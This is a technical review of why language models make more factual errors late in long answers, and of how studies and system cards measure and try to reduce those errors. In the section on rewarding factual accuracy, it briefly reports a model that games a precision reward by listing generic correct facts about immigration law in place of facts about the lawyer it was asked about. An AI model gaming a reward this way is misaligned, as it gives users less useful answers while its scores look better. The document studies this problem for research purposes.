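Suppose only two tokens can follow "born in" in Ilse Verhagen's biography: the correct "1891" and the false "1893". The model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the stronger model gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for "1891" and ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for "1893". The mean of δ is 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.31. The mean of δ² is 0.87, which is the sum of the squared mean (0.10) and the variance (0.77).

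Compare a second choice, where the model is much more confident:

| | Unsure model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 60%, 40% | 95%, 5% |
| Stronger model's probabilities | 90%, 10% | 99.9%, 0.1% |
| Model's entropy | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Mean of δ | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Variance of δ | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The entropy falls by more than two thirds, while the variance barely changes. The confident model still writes the second token one time in twenty, though the stronger model assigns that token almost no probability. Someone who saw only the first row of probabilities would have little warning. Chakrabarti calls this combination of low entropy, low mean and high variance the precarious state.

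In his account of snowballing, a model that is uncertain has high entropy and may draw a false token, which becomes part of the context. Ordinary grammar then makes the next few words easy to predict, so the entropy drops, but the two models' predictions now differ on how to continue from a false premise. In the four smaller Qwen3 models, the spike in entropy halved within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens of the first false claim in an answer, while the spike in the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. The entropy spike was also the shorter of the two when he used DeepSeek-V3, from another family, as the stronger model.

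Five tokens is still only a few words, so the spike is too short to explain a decline over a whole answer. The levels at which the two measures eventually settle support the theory less. For Qwen3-8B, both settled about 10% higher after the false claim than before it, with entropy going from 0.57 to 0.63 and the standard deviation of δ from 0.75 to 0.82. In the three smaller models, entropy stayed proportionally further above its earlier level than the standard deviation did.

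He also overstates what the algebra shows when he argues that no component of the variance can be computed from the model alone. With two candidates, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two values of δ. The model alone is enough to compute p, its probability for one of the candidates, but not the disagreement.

On biographies, the variance's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% for Qwen3-1.7B to 49% for Qwen3-14B. Both the variance and the squared mean shrank as the models grew, but the squared mean shrank faster. The precarious state was more common between two false claims than between a false claim and a true one, mainly in Qwen3-14B, where it covered 40% of the tokens between two false claims and 23% of those between a false claim and a true one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 38% and 36%.

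None of these quantities measures falsehood directly. Two models can differ in wording as well as in facts such as a birth year. Qwen3-14B, the stronger model used as the reference for several of these measurements, is wrong on about a third of the claims it makes late in biographies.

### Shrinking the variance while the model writes

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. While the model wrote, the stronger model ran alongside it and watched for points where the first model gave unusually little probability to the token that the stronger one preferred. At or just after each such point, for a window of two tokens, the software replaced the model's probabilities with

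q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + ν · δ(x))

Here μ is the mean of δ before the change. The term with λ lowers the probability of tokens whose δ is far above or below μ, and ν is set to keep the mean at μ. The model then continued from the drawn token, and Claude checked the later claims.

| Model | Later claims unsupported, normal writing | With reduced variance | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
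| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 22% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 12% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 9% | 60% |

The reduction was statistically significant for all six models. Answers stayed the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the variance did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is some evidence that the direction of the change matters.

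It is less clear how the method achieves this. With two candidate tokens, it couldn't change anything, because fixing the mean would fix both probabilities. Suppose a third token, "the", could also follow "born in", as in "born in the Netherlands".

| Next token | Model | Stronger model | After halving the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1891" | 50% | 70% | 26% |
| "the" | 30% | 25% | 64% |
| "1893" | 20% | 5% | 10% |

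The false and true years both become half as likely. The method moves probability to the token to which the two models assign similar probabilities, and here that token continues the sentence without giving a date. If something similar happened in the experiment, part of the improvement would come from safer, vaguer statements. Counting claims wouldn't reveal this, because "born in the Netherlands" and "born in 1891" each count as one claim.

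The stronger model's knowledge also enters the calculation through δ, even when the mean is held fixed. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a controller could do, not as a practical way to generate text, because it needs the stronger model at every step. He also chose the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the effect. The Qwen3 and OLMo results are based on only 20 to 23 answers per model.

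A second experiment applied the same change only between two consecutive false claims. It "prevented" 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and the setting. This is weak evidence, because the experiment selected only cases where the second claim was originally false. Letting the model write that claim again without the change would sometimes produce a true one, and the experiment had no such control. In the clustering data, 32% of the claims that followed a false claim were true for Qwen3-1.7B, 40% for Qwen3-4B and 50% for Qwen3-8B. The intervention's highest rates for these models were 28%, 52% and 39%. These rates come from different samples, however, and the reruns reused the original random numbers, which may have kept them closer to the first answer.

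All these results depend on labels from one automated verifier, and the study includes no human check of them. As a safeguard, the study reports that a marker computed only from δ, without the labels, separates supported from unsupported tokens moderately well, ranking a random pair of one each correctly about 70% of the time. Chakrabarti, the sole author, lists a human spot check and a second judge among the open tasks.

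### Semantic entropy after the first error

If a model's uncertainty drops after a false claim, methods that use that uncertainty to detect hallucinations should work less well on the claims that follow. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy. He took 25 answers to each prompt, used a program to classify each one as supporting, contradicting or not addressing a given false claim, and computed the entropy of the shares in the three categories.

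In four Qwen3 models, the average signal was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.255 for first false claims and 0.167 for the later ones. There were 2,858 first false claims and 10,900 later ones, though each answer can have only one first false claim.

Entropy may drop simply because later claims tend to be more specific, and most of the other 25 answers may not mention them. If 24 answers don't address a claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.168, even though the model has shown no confidence in the claim. The published comparison also leaves out true claims. Even a reduced entropy could help identify false claims if entropy is lower still for true ones, so the abstract's description of this failure as "invisible to the model itself" is stronger than the test supports.

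### Other evidence on size

No replication or published criticism of the study seems to have appeared yet. Older results offer a partial check. The drift scores that Spataru and colleagues measured hardly changed with size across Llama 2 models. This fits the absolute figures better than the relative ones, because the formula for the drift score can be rewritten as

½ + ½ × (precision before the split − precision after it)

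The drift score measures the drop in percentage points. The drop at the best split averaged 53 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 56 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Chance inflates all drift scores, including these, but a large increase with model size should still have shown up.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in long answers than in separate questions for every model except two of the smallest, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 1B. Those two had very low accuracy in both formats, so it had little room to fall. Qwen3-0.6B's error rate rose only slightly in relative terms because it was already high. At every model size, the two formats gave the same result for a fact, right or wrong, 73% to 78% of the time, but that figure counts two wrong answers as a match. The study doesn't break down the effect of position or runs of errors by model size.

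Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. Fan and colleagues found that more capable models hallucinate less overall in conversations.

Thinking could matter more than size, but none of the models in the 2026 scaling study used it. In Amit and colleagues' tasks, both thinking models and ordinary ones were less accurate when more of their answer so far was wrong. That comparison was observational, so harder problems may explain some of the difference. The models ranged from 0.5 to 358 billion parameters, but the results are not separated by size. Planting the same errors in the answers of small and large models from one family, and comparing how many percentage points of accuracy each loses, would test the claim about size without the changing base rate.

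## Tests of methods for reducing late errors

Each explanation for late errors suggests a different remedy. If the model runs out of reliable facts, it could stop earlier or leave out low-confidence claims. If the growing text is the problem, the model could write its answer in separate parts. If errors propagate, the model has to catch them before it builds on them. Earlier sections describe the step-by-step prompt, thinking, trimmed histories and Chakrabarti's variance reduction, which mostly aim to stop errors from propagating.

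Most tests of methods for reducing late errors report average precision, which can rise without any claim becoming more accurate. Suppose an answer has ten claims, with an error rate of 10% in the first five and 40% in the last five. Dropping four of the last five at random lowers the average error rate from 25% to 15%, because (5 × 10% + 1 × 40%) / 6 = 15%, but it also lowers the expected number of correct claims from 7.5 to 5.1. A gain in precision is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the correct claims that remain.

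### Stopping earlier and resampling sentences

Spataru and colleagues tried several methods on Llama 2 70B's biographies of 500 people. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures for precision and number of claims.

| Method | Claims | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length text | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
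| Stop when an ending is likely | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop when consistency falls | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Resample each sentence | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Resample, and stop when consistency falls | 22.8 | 63.7% | 14.5 | 8.3 |
| One external lookup | 42.3 | 43.9% | 18.6 | 23.7 |
| Unlimited external lookups | 19.4 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 8.8 |

No working system can stop exactly at the drift point, because finding that point requires knowing which claims are correct. Even stopping exactly there removes 58% of the correct claims along with 92% of the incorrect ones.

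The consistency rule is a practical substitute. The model writes three more biographies of the same person, and a program measures how much each sentence of the original differs from the most similar sentence in each of the others, because invented details tend to change between versions. The rule cuts the text before the first sentence whose difference score is more than 70% above that of the opening sentence. This keeps 58% of the correct claims and 26% of the incorrect ones, and takes about nine times the computation. A stricter threshold of 30% raises precision to 70.2% but keeps only 35% of the correct claims.

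A rule that needs less computation ends the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the five most probable next tokens. Its precision is about ten points lower than that of a consistency rule that leaves a similar number of claims.

A fixed length limit helped much less. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, kept only the first ten sentences of biographies by Llama 2 70B Chat, and precision rose from 41.3% to 42.7%. Ten sentences may be too many, since the drift point often comes much earlier. The consistency rule can also cut an obscure person's biography sooner than a famous person's. That would raise precision across all claims even if no biography got worse towards the end, so some of the rule's gain may come from this rather than from removing late errors.

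In resampling, the model writes five candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps the most consistent one that does not repeat an earlier sentence. The biographies stay nearly as long as before and contain more correct claims, so the gain in precision does not come from shortening them. Resampling takes roughly 40 times the computation.

Both methods worked less well on text other than biographies. Spataru and colleagues had the model write 5,000 articles on varied Wikipedia subjects and compared them with the real articles on four measures of accuracy. Resampling raised all four scores, but both stopping rules lowered two of them. The rule that needs less computation lowered one of those two from 19.5 to 12.7.

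External lookups did not make the model's writing accurate again. Llama could send questions to Atlas, a smaller model that retrieves documents, but one lookup left precision about the same. Unlimited lookups raised precision mainly by shortening the text, and 54 of the 500 biographies then contained no facts. Llama sent needless questions, handled wrong replies poorly and sometimes wrote an invented paragraph about the lookup system. It had only one example of how to use the tool, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained to search. In the HALLUHARD conversations, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

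### Working in parts

For summaries, Yang and colleagues tested four methods with Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia inputs of 7,000 tokens:

- Chunking splits the document, summarises each piece separately and merges the results.
- Sparse attention computes only part of the attention between tokens, mainly to save time.
- LongWriter is a version of Llama with extra training on long outputs.
- Context-aware decoding compares the model's token probabilities with and without the document, and favours tokens that the document makes more likely.

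The table gives the faithfulness of each fifth of the summary, along with the sensitivity score, which measures how far the last fifth falls below the rest.

| Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| Chunking | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
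| Sparse attention | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

Context-aware decoding made each of the first four parts of the summary more faithful and left the last unchanged at 0.64. Its mean is as high as that of chunking, and a reader would be better off with its summary than with the ordinary one. Its sensitivity score is worse than that of ordinary decoding only because the first four parts improved and the last did not.

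LongWriter's score is misleading in the other direction. It is lower than the ordinary summary's, but the faithfulness of the fourth part fell from 0.73 to 0.63, so part of the decline moved earlier, where it hardly affects the score. A method could even get a perfect zero by making the first four parts as unfaithful as the last. A position score is therefore safe to interpret only alongside the values for all the parts.

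Chunking improved the ending's score from 0.64 to 0.75. It requires a separate run for each piece and a merging step, and Yang and colleagues regard it as a workaround, since the model still cannot write a faithful long summary directly from a long document. They tested one model at one input length, and sensitivity at a single length fluctuates by several points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The improvement could also have more than one cause, because each partial summary has a shorter source, less preceding text and fewer earlier errors to build on.

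### Saying only what the model knows

Two methods from 2026 train a model to judge its own claims and keep the doubtful ones out of the answer. Both depend on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives claims 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, call their method calibration-aware generation. They prepare the training examples in five steps:

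1. A thinking model reasons about a prompt and answers it.
2. A verifier splits each reasoning step into atomic claims, checks them through web search and computes the share that the sources support.
3. A step whose share reaches a threshold gets the label "reliable". Other factual steps get the label "unreliable".
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. It drops or softens the rest and adds nothing new.
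5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

After training, the model generates the labels itself, without a search. Smaller models can also be trained a second time, with a larger model guiding them token by token on texts they generated.

The choice of threshold reflects a trade-off. If a correct claim is worth u₁ and an incorrect one costs u₂, a claim with probability p of being correct is worth including when

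p ≥ u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 80%. In practice, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one that worked best.

Averaged over five sets of prompts, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% after the main training, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Qwen3-14B's precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5%, and its recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%, even though its answers contained 61% fewer tokens.

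The small loss in published recall cannot show how many correct claims disappeared with the missing text. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by K, a typical number for that set of prompts, and is capped at 100%. An answer with twice K correct claims could therefore lose half of them and still score 100%.

There is better evidence that the method does more than shorten answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the reliability labels from the reasoning, much of the benefit disappeared. On biographies, Qwen3-14B's combined score for precision and recall was 43.5 before training, 48.1 after training without the labels and 54.7 after training with them. Changing labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, so the labels do affect what the model writes.

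Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, assign confidence to individual claims instead of reasoning steps. Their model reasons about the question, then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. The system drops every claim below 0.8, and the model writes the answer from the rest.

Training has three stages. The model first learns to list relevant claims that a verifier can check. It then learns to prefer corrected confidence values over its original ones for the same claims. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct claims with

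reward = Σ (zₖ − 0.6)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. This last stage leaves the confidence values alone. When Liu and Wang trained accuracy and confidence together, about 95% of the confidence values ended up above 0.9.

Llama 3.1 8B's precision on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9% after training. This may not be mainly because the model got better at distinguishing its correct claims from its incorrect ones. In biographies, the trained model's confidence ranked a random correct claim above a random incorrect one 68% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on the original model's token probabilities. Recall, which Liu and Wang measured on a different set of questions, stayed close to the original model's.

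This kind of recall may not reveal a loss of detail. In one example used to prepare the training data, about a clash between police and strikers in 1886, the claim that two demonstrators died has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that several died has a confidence of 0.95. Keeping only the second claim makes the answer less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

A model could instead keep a doubtful claim and say that it is unsure. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write long answers covering specified facts and to express any uncertainty. They treated a fact as unknown to a model if the model failed five separate attempts to answer a question about it. Every model expressed uncertainty about fewer than 10% of its unknown facts.

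Training Llama 3 8B on long answers with expressions of uncertainty raised that share from 1.1% to 40.7%. But the share of known facts that the model stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell even among the facts it stated without hedging, from 58.0% to 51.5%.

### Checking a draft without rereading it

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses error propagation more directly. The model writes a draft, lists questions to test its claims, answers them and writes a corrected version. For the claim that a war lasted from 1846 to 1848, the question might be when the war began and ended.

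The researchers varied whether the model could see the draft while answering. They also tried adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft. The table shows the results for biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The counts of correct and incorrect claims are estimates based on average precision and length.

| Version | Claims | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
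|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Checked with the draft in view | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Checked separately | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Checked separately, then compared | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

When the model could see its draft, it tended to repeat its mistakes. Hiding the draft helped somewhat, but the explicit comparison helped more. The full method removed about half of the incorrect claims but only about one in twenty of the correct ones, so shortening alone cannot explain its higher precision.

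On questions that ask for a list, open verification questions, which ask for the fact itself, worked better than yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with whatever fact a yes/no question contained, right or wrong. Braun found the opposite bias, towards "no", in later models. Open questions avoid both biases.

Separate checking can correct an error only if the model has learned the correct fact. The search-based PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version that answers the verification questions from retrieved documents, retrieves more documents when its confidence is low, and flags claims it cannot verify.

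Models can also be trained to check their own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to answer a question, answer a verification question without relying on its first reply, then answer the original question again. This teaches the model to retract a wrong answer, but the method covers questions with one short answer, so it does not show whether a model would do the same halfway through a biography.

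### Rewarding factual accuracy

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate long answers, but a careless reward invites shortcuts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering and tested rewards of the form

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and R is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts.

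| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | — |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding only precision and detail gave the best factual scores but the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law, then listed many correct facts about immigration law in general. Adding a reward for relevance largely prevented this.

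With that reward, the model made about half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, so precision did not rise merely because the answers got shorter. Simpler supervised training on the most accurate of ten sampled answers raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. When Luo and colleagues used a reward of this type on Llama 3.1 8B, recall rose from 68% to 81% while precision stayed at about 63%. Liu and Wang report that their method scored 65.9% on biographies, compared with 47.1% for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. But they took the 47.1% from the earlier paper, where the untrained model scored 25.9%, while in Liu and Wang's own measurement the untrained model scored 45.7%. Both methods therefore gained about 20 percentage points over the untrained model.

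Thinking alone did not bring such gains. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, averaged 44.7% precision on the same prompts, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-thinking counterpart. After training for factual accuracy, Llama's reasoning relied more on synthesis, summary and comparison than on the backtracking and self-checking common in mathematical reasoning. The model may have learned mainly to choose more accurate claims before writing, rather than to retract false ones.

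Two other rewards relate to the causes of late errors. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports, which could stop an error before later steps use it, but it targets questions that combine several facts rather than long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses long answers but also penalizes excessive length, so any gain in precision should be judged alongside the number of correct claims.

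### Evidence on late claims

Results by position are available only for the biography methods that Spataru and colleagues tried and for the four summary methods. The main results for calibration-aware generation, claim-level confidence, Chain-of-Verification and reinforcement learning are averages over whole answers, which don't show whether a method reduces late errors. Context-aware decoding, for example, improved summaries as a whole but left their last fifth as unfaithful as before.

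The evidence on biographies is also indirect. The drift score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 with the consistency rule and to 0.75 with resampling. But a text with only correct claims scores 0.5 at every split point, so removing errors from a mostly wrong text can lower the score even if the remaining errors are still concentrated at the end.

The five-fact prompts by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues fix the facts and their order, so they offer a fairer test than measuring errors in the last fifth of a text before and after filtering. Filtering changes which facts come last. A method that reduces late errors should raise accuracy on the fifth fact without making the model leave it out.

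## Why single-answer tests do not register these effects

An average over a long answer can hide late errors, but many published tests of factual accuracy involve no long answers at all. In a single-answer test, the model answers a question that has one short correct answer, and the grader looks only at that answer. The hallucination results in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, come from SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand such questions. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

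### What one short answer leaves out

A single-answer test asks each question in a fresh session, so no earlier claims precede the graded one. The context contains neither an earlier error that could propagate nor enough text to produce long-context effects. A thinking model may write a lot of reasoning before it answers and make errors there, but the grader scores only the final answer.

A short question also determines which fact the model has to supply, whereas in a long answer the model chooses the facts. Short questions could detect facts exhaustion if the tester asked about the facts that the model had put near the end of its long answers. A question set written in advance doesn't do this, because the tester doesn't know which facts the model will choose.

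A snowballed claim is by definition one that the model can recognise as false when asked about it separately, so a short test misses it. When asked whether 9677 is prime in 2023, GPT-4 wrongly gave 13 as a factor, yet it would have scored a point on the separate question "Does 13 divide 9677?" On the original question, it would have lost one point for its first word, and the score would not have counted the false factorisation that followed.

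### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each get 5% of isolated questions wrong, and both then write answers of 60 claims. The first model's error rate stays at 5% throughout. The second's rises in a straight line from 5% at the first claim to 15% at the last, an average of 10%. The expected numbers of errors are

60 × 5% = 3 and 60 × 10% = 6

If errors are independent, the first model writes a flawless answer about once in 22 attempts and the second about once in 570. Both models score 95% on the short test, and adding more questions would only make those scores more precise.

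Grading the long answers breaks the tie, but an average still doesn't show where the errors are. The following three patterns have the same average.

| Error rate | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rising | 5.9% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 10% |
| Jump at the end | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |

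Each pattern produces an average of six errors per answer. If errors are independent, each also produces a flawless answer less than once in 500 attempts. Neither the average error count nor the share of flawed answers can therefore distinguish the patterns. Someone who relies on the closing paragraph of an answer would care a great deal whether its error rate is 10% or 30%.

Checking long answers is expensive, so an evaluator might check only ten randomly chosen claims from each. That gives a fair estimate of an answer's average error rate. But if the evaluator pools the claims without recording their positions, the three patterns look identical. Checking only the first ten claims would be worse, because the second model from the example gets 5.8% of those wrong, hardly more than the first model's 5%.

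### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has results for both short and long answers. The long answers respond to LongFact prompts, which ask for details about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and to FActScore's biography prompts. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and further runs of o3 with web access checked them in batches of ten. The table combines the SimpleQA scores with the claim-level error rates from the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The models answered without web access.

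| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | Concepts: false claims | Objects: false claims | Biographies: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
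| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

(The chart's labels are easy to misread. The figures for objects match those that Nature reported for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, as quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.)

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking and o3 differ by one point in accuracy, but in biographies o3 gets more than six times as large a share of its claims wrong. Part of this mismatch arises because accuracy counts only correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is slightly less accurate but declines to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. The share of wrong answers is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and o4-mini also gets a larger share of its claims wrong in biographies.

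Some mismatch between short tests and long answers remains even when the short test is scored by counting wrong answers. GPT-4o gets more SimpleQA questions wrong than o3 does, yet the share of false claims in its biographies is less than a quarter of o3's. This is good evidence that a short test can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's long answers. It is not evidence of snowballing, because GPT-4o may include safer facts or write less, and OpenAI doesn't report answer lengths for these prompts.

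OpenAI published the share of responses that were flawed in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on. Its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has three figures for each model.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
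| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These answers are short. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate per claim imply about 7.5 claims per response, so a fifth of a response would contain one or two claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The published share is 4.8% of responses, but it counts only major errors, while the claim-level rate includes minor ones, so comparing the two doesn't establish whether errors cluster.

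Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* card, from December 2025, again used prompts typical of ChatGPT. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate was a quarter of its August figure, but its share of flawed responses was higher, so the prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed.

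The headline figures for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 were relative. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. If that figure compares the number of hallucinated claims rather than their rate, shorter answers could account for some of the drop.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures the share of Astra's responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the flagged one. The cases are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns against reading the first share as a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has one subsection on hallucinations, which also uses cases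 flagged by users.

Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview include several sets of separate questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the results, lists scores of 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and 60.1% on 100Q-Hard.

None of these published results gives an error rate by position in the answer or by answer length. OpenAI already collects much of the data needed to calculate these rates. Its grader lists every relevant claim in a LongFact answer, so OpenAI would only have to record where each claim occurs to calculate an error rate for each fifth of the answer. For HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI reports average answer lengths in the Astra card and adjusts the scores for them, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Outsiders can't easily calculate these rates themselves. Anka Reuel and Mike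 Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), said that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### The case for short tests

Short tests are quick to grade, and people rarely dispute the answers. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. When they had two postgraduate students check just over 120 claims in ten long answers about research papers, the work took around ten hours, and the students disagreed on 7.5% of the judgements about whether a source supported the claim. Automated checking is faster but adds its own errors. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI found on inspection that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

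Short questions also measure the knowledge that long answers draw on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining. These errors don't depend on an earlier mistake, and a short test finds them with little effort. The test also provides a baseline for long answers, since measuring how much accuracy a model loses in the long format requires knowing how well it does when asked about the same facts separately.

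Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing this scoring rather than adding new hallucination tests, because a few extra tests won't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Better scoring could reduce errors late in a long text if it taught models to leave out doubtful details. It would do less to prevent errors that a model makes only because of what it has already written.

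Short tests are worth keeping because they cost little to run, but their scores don't measure how accurate long answers are. GPT-5 thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, while in Fan and colleagues' conversations, even the best set-up with web search hallucinated about 30% of claims.

### Measurements that would reveal late errors

The most direct measurement is to divide each response into fifths and compute the precision of each. For the second model in the 60-claim example, this would show the error rate rising from 5.9% to 14.1%. The main problem is that later facts tend to be harder. To help separate difficulty from position, an evaluator can list the facts to cover in the prompt and run it once in each order. Errors that move with the facts are due to difficulty, while errors that stay at the end are due to position. Testing accurate models also requires large samples. An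 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 claims in each of the two fifths compared, or roughly 190 answers of 60 claims, and more if errors cluster.

A test can also run the same prompt at several lengths instead of dividing up each answer. If the second model's error rate depends only on how many claims it has already written, it gets 6.6% of claims wrong in a 20-claim answer and 10% in a 60-claim answer, while the first model stays at 5%. But asking for a longer answer also changes its content. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring a final section with a fixed topic and length, though this measures only the effect of the text before that section.

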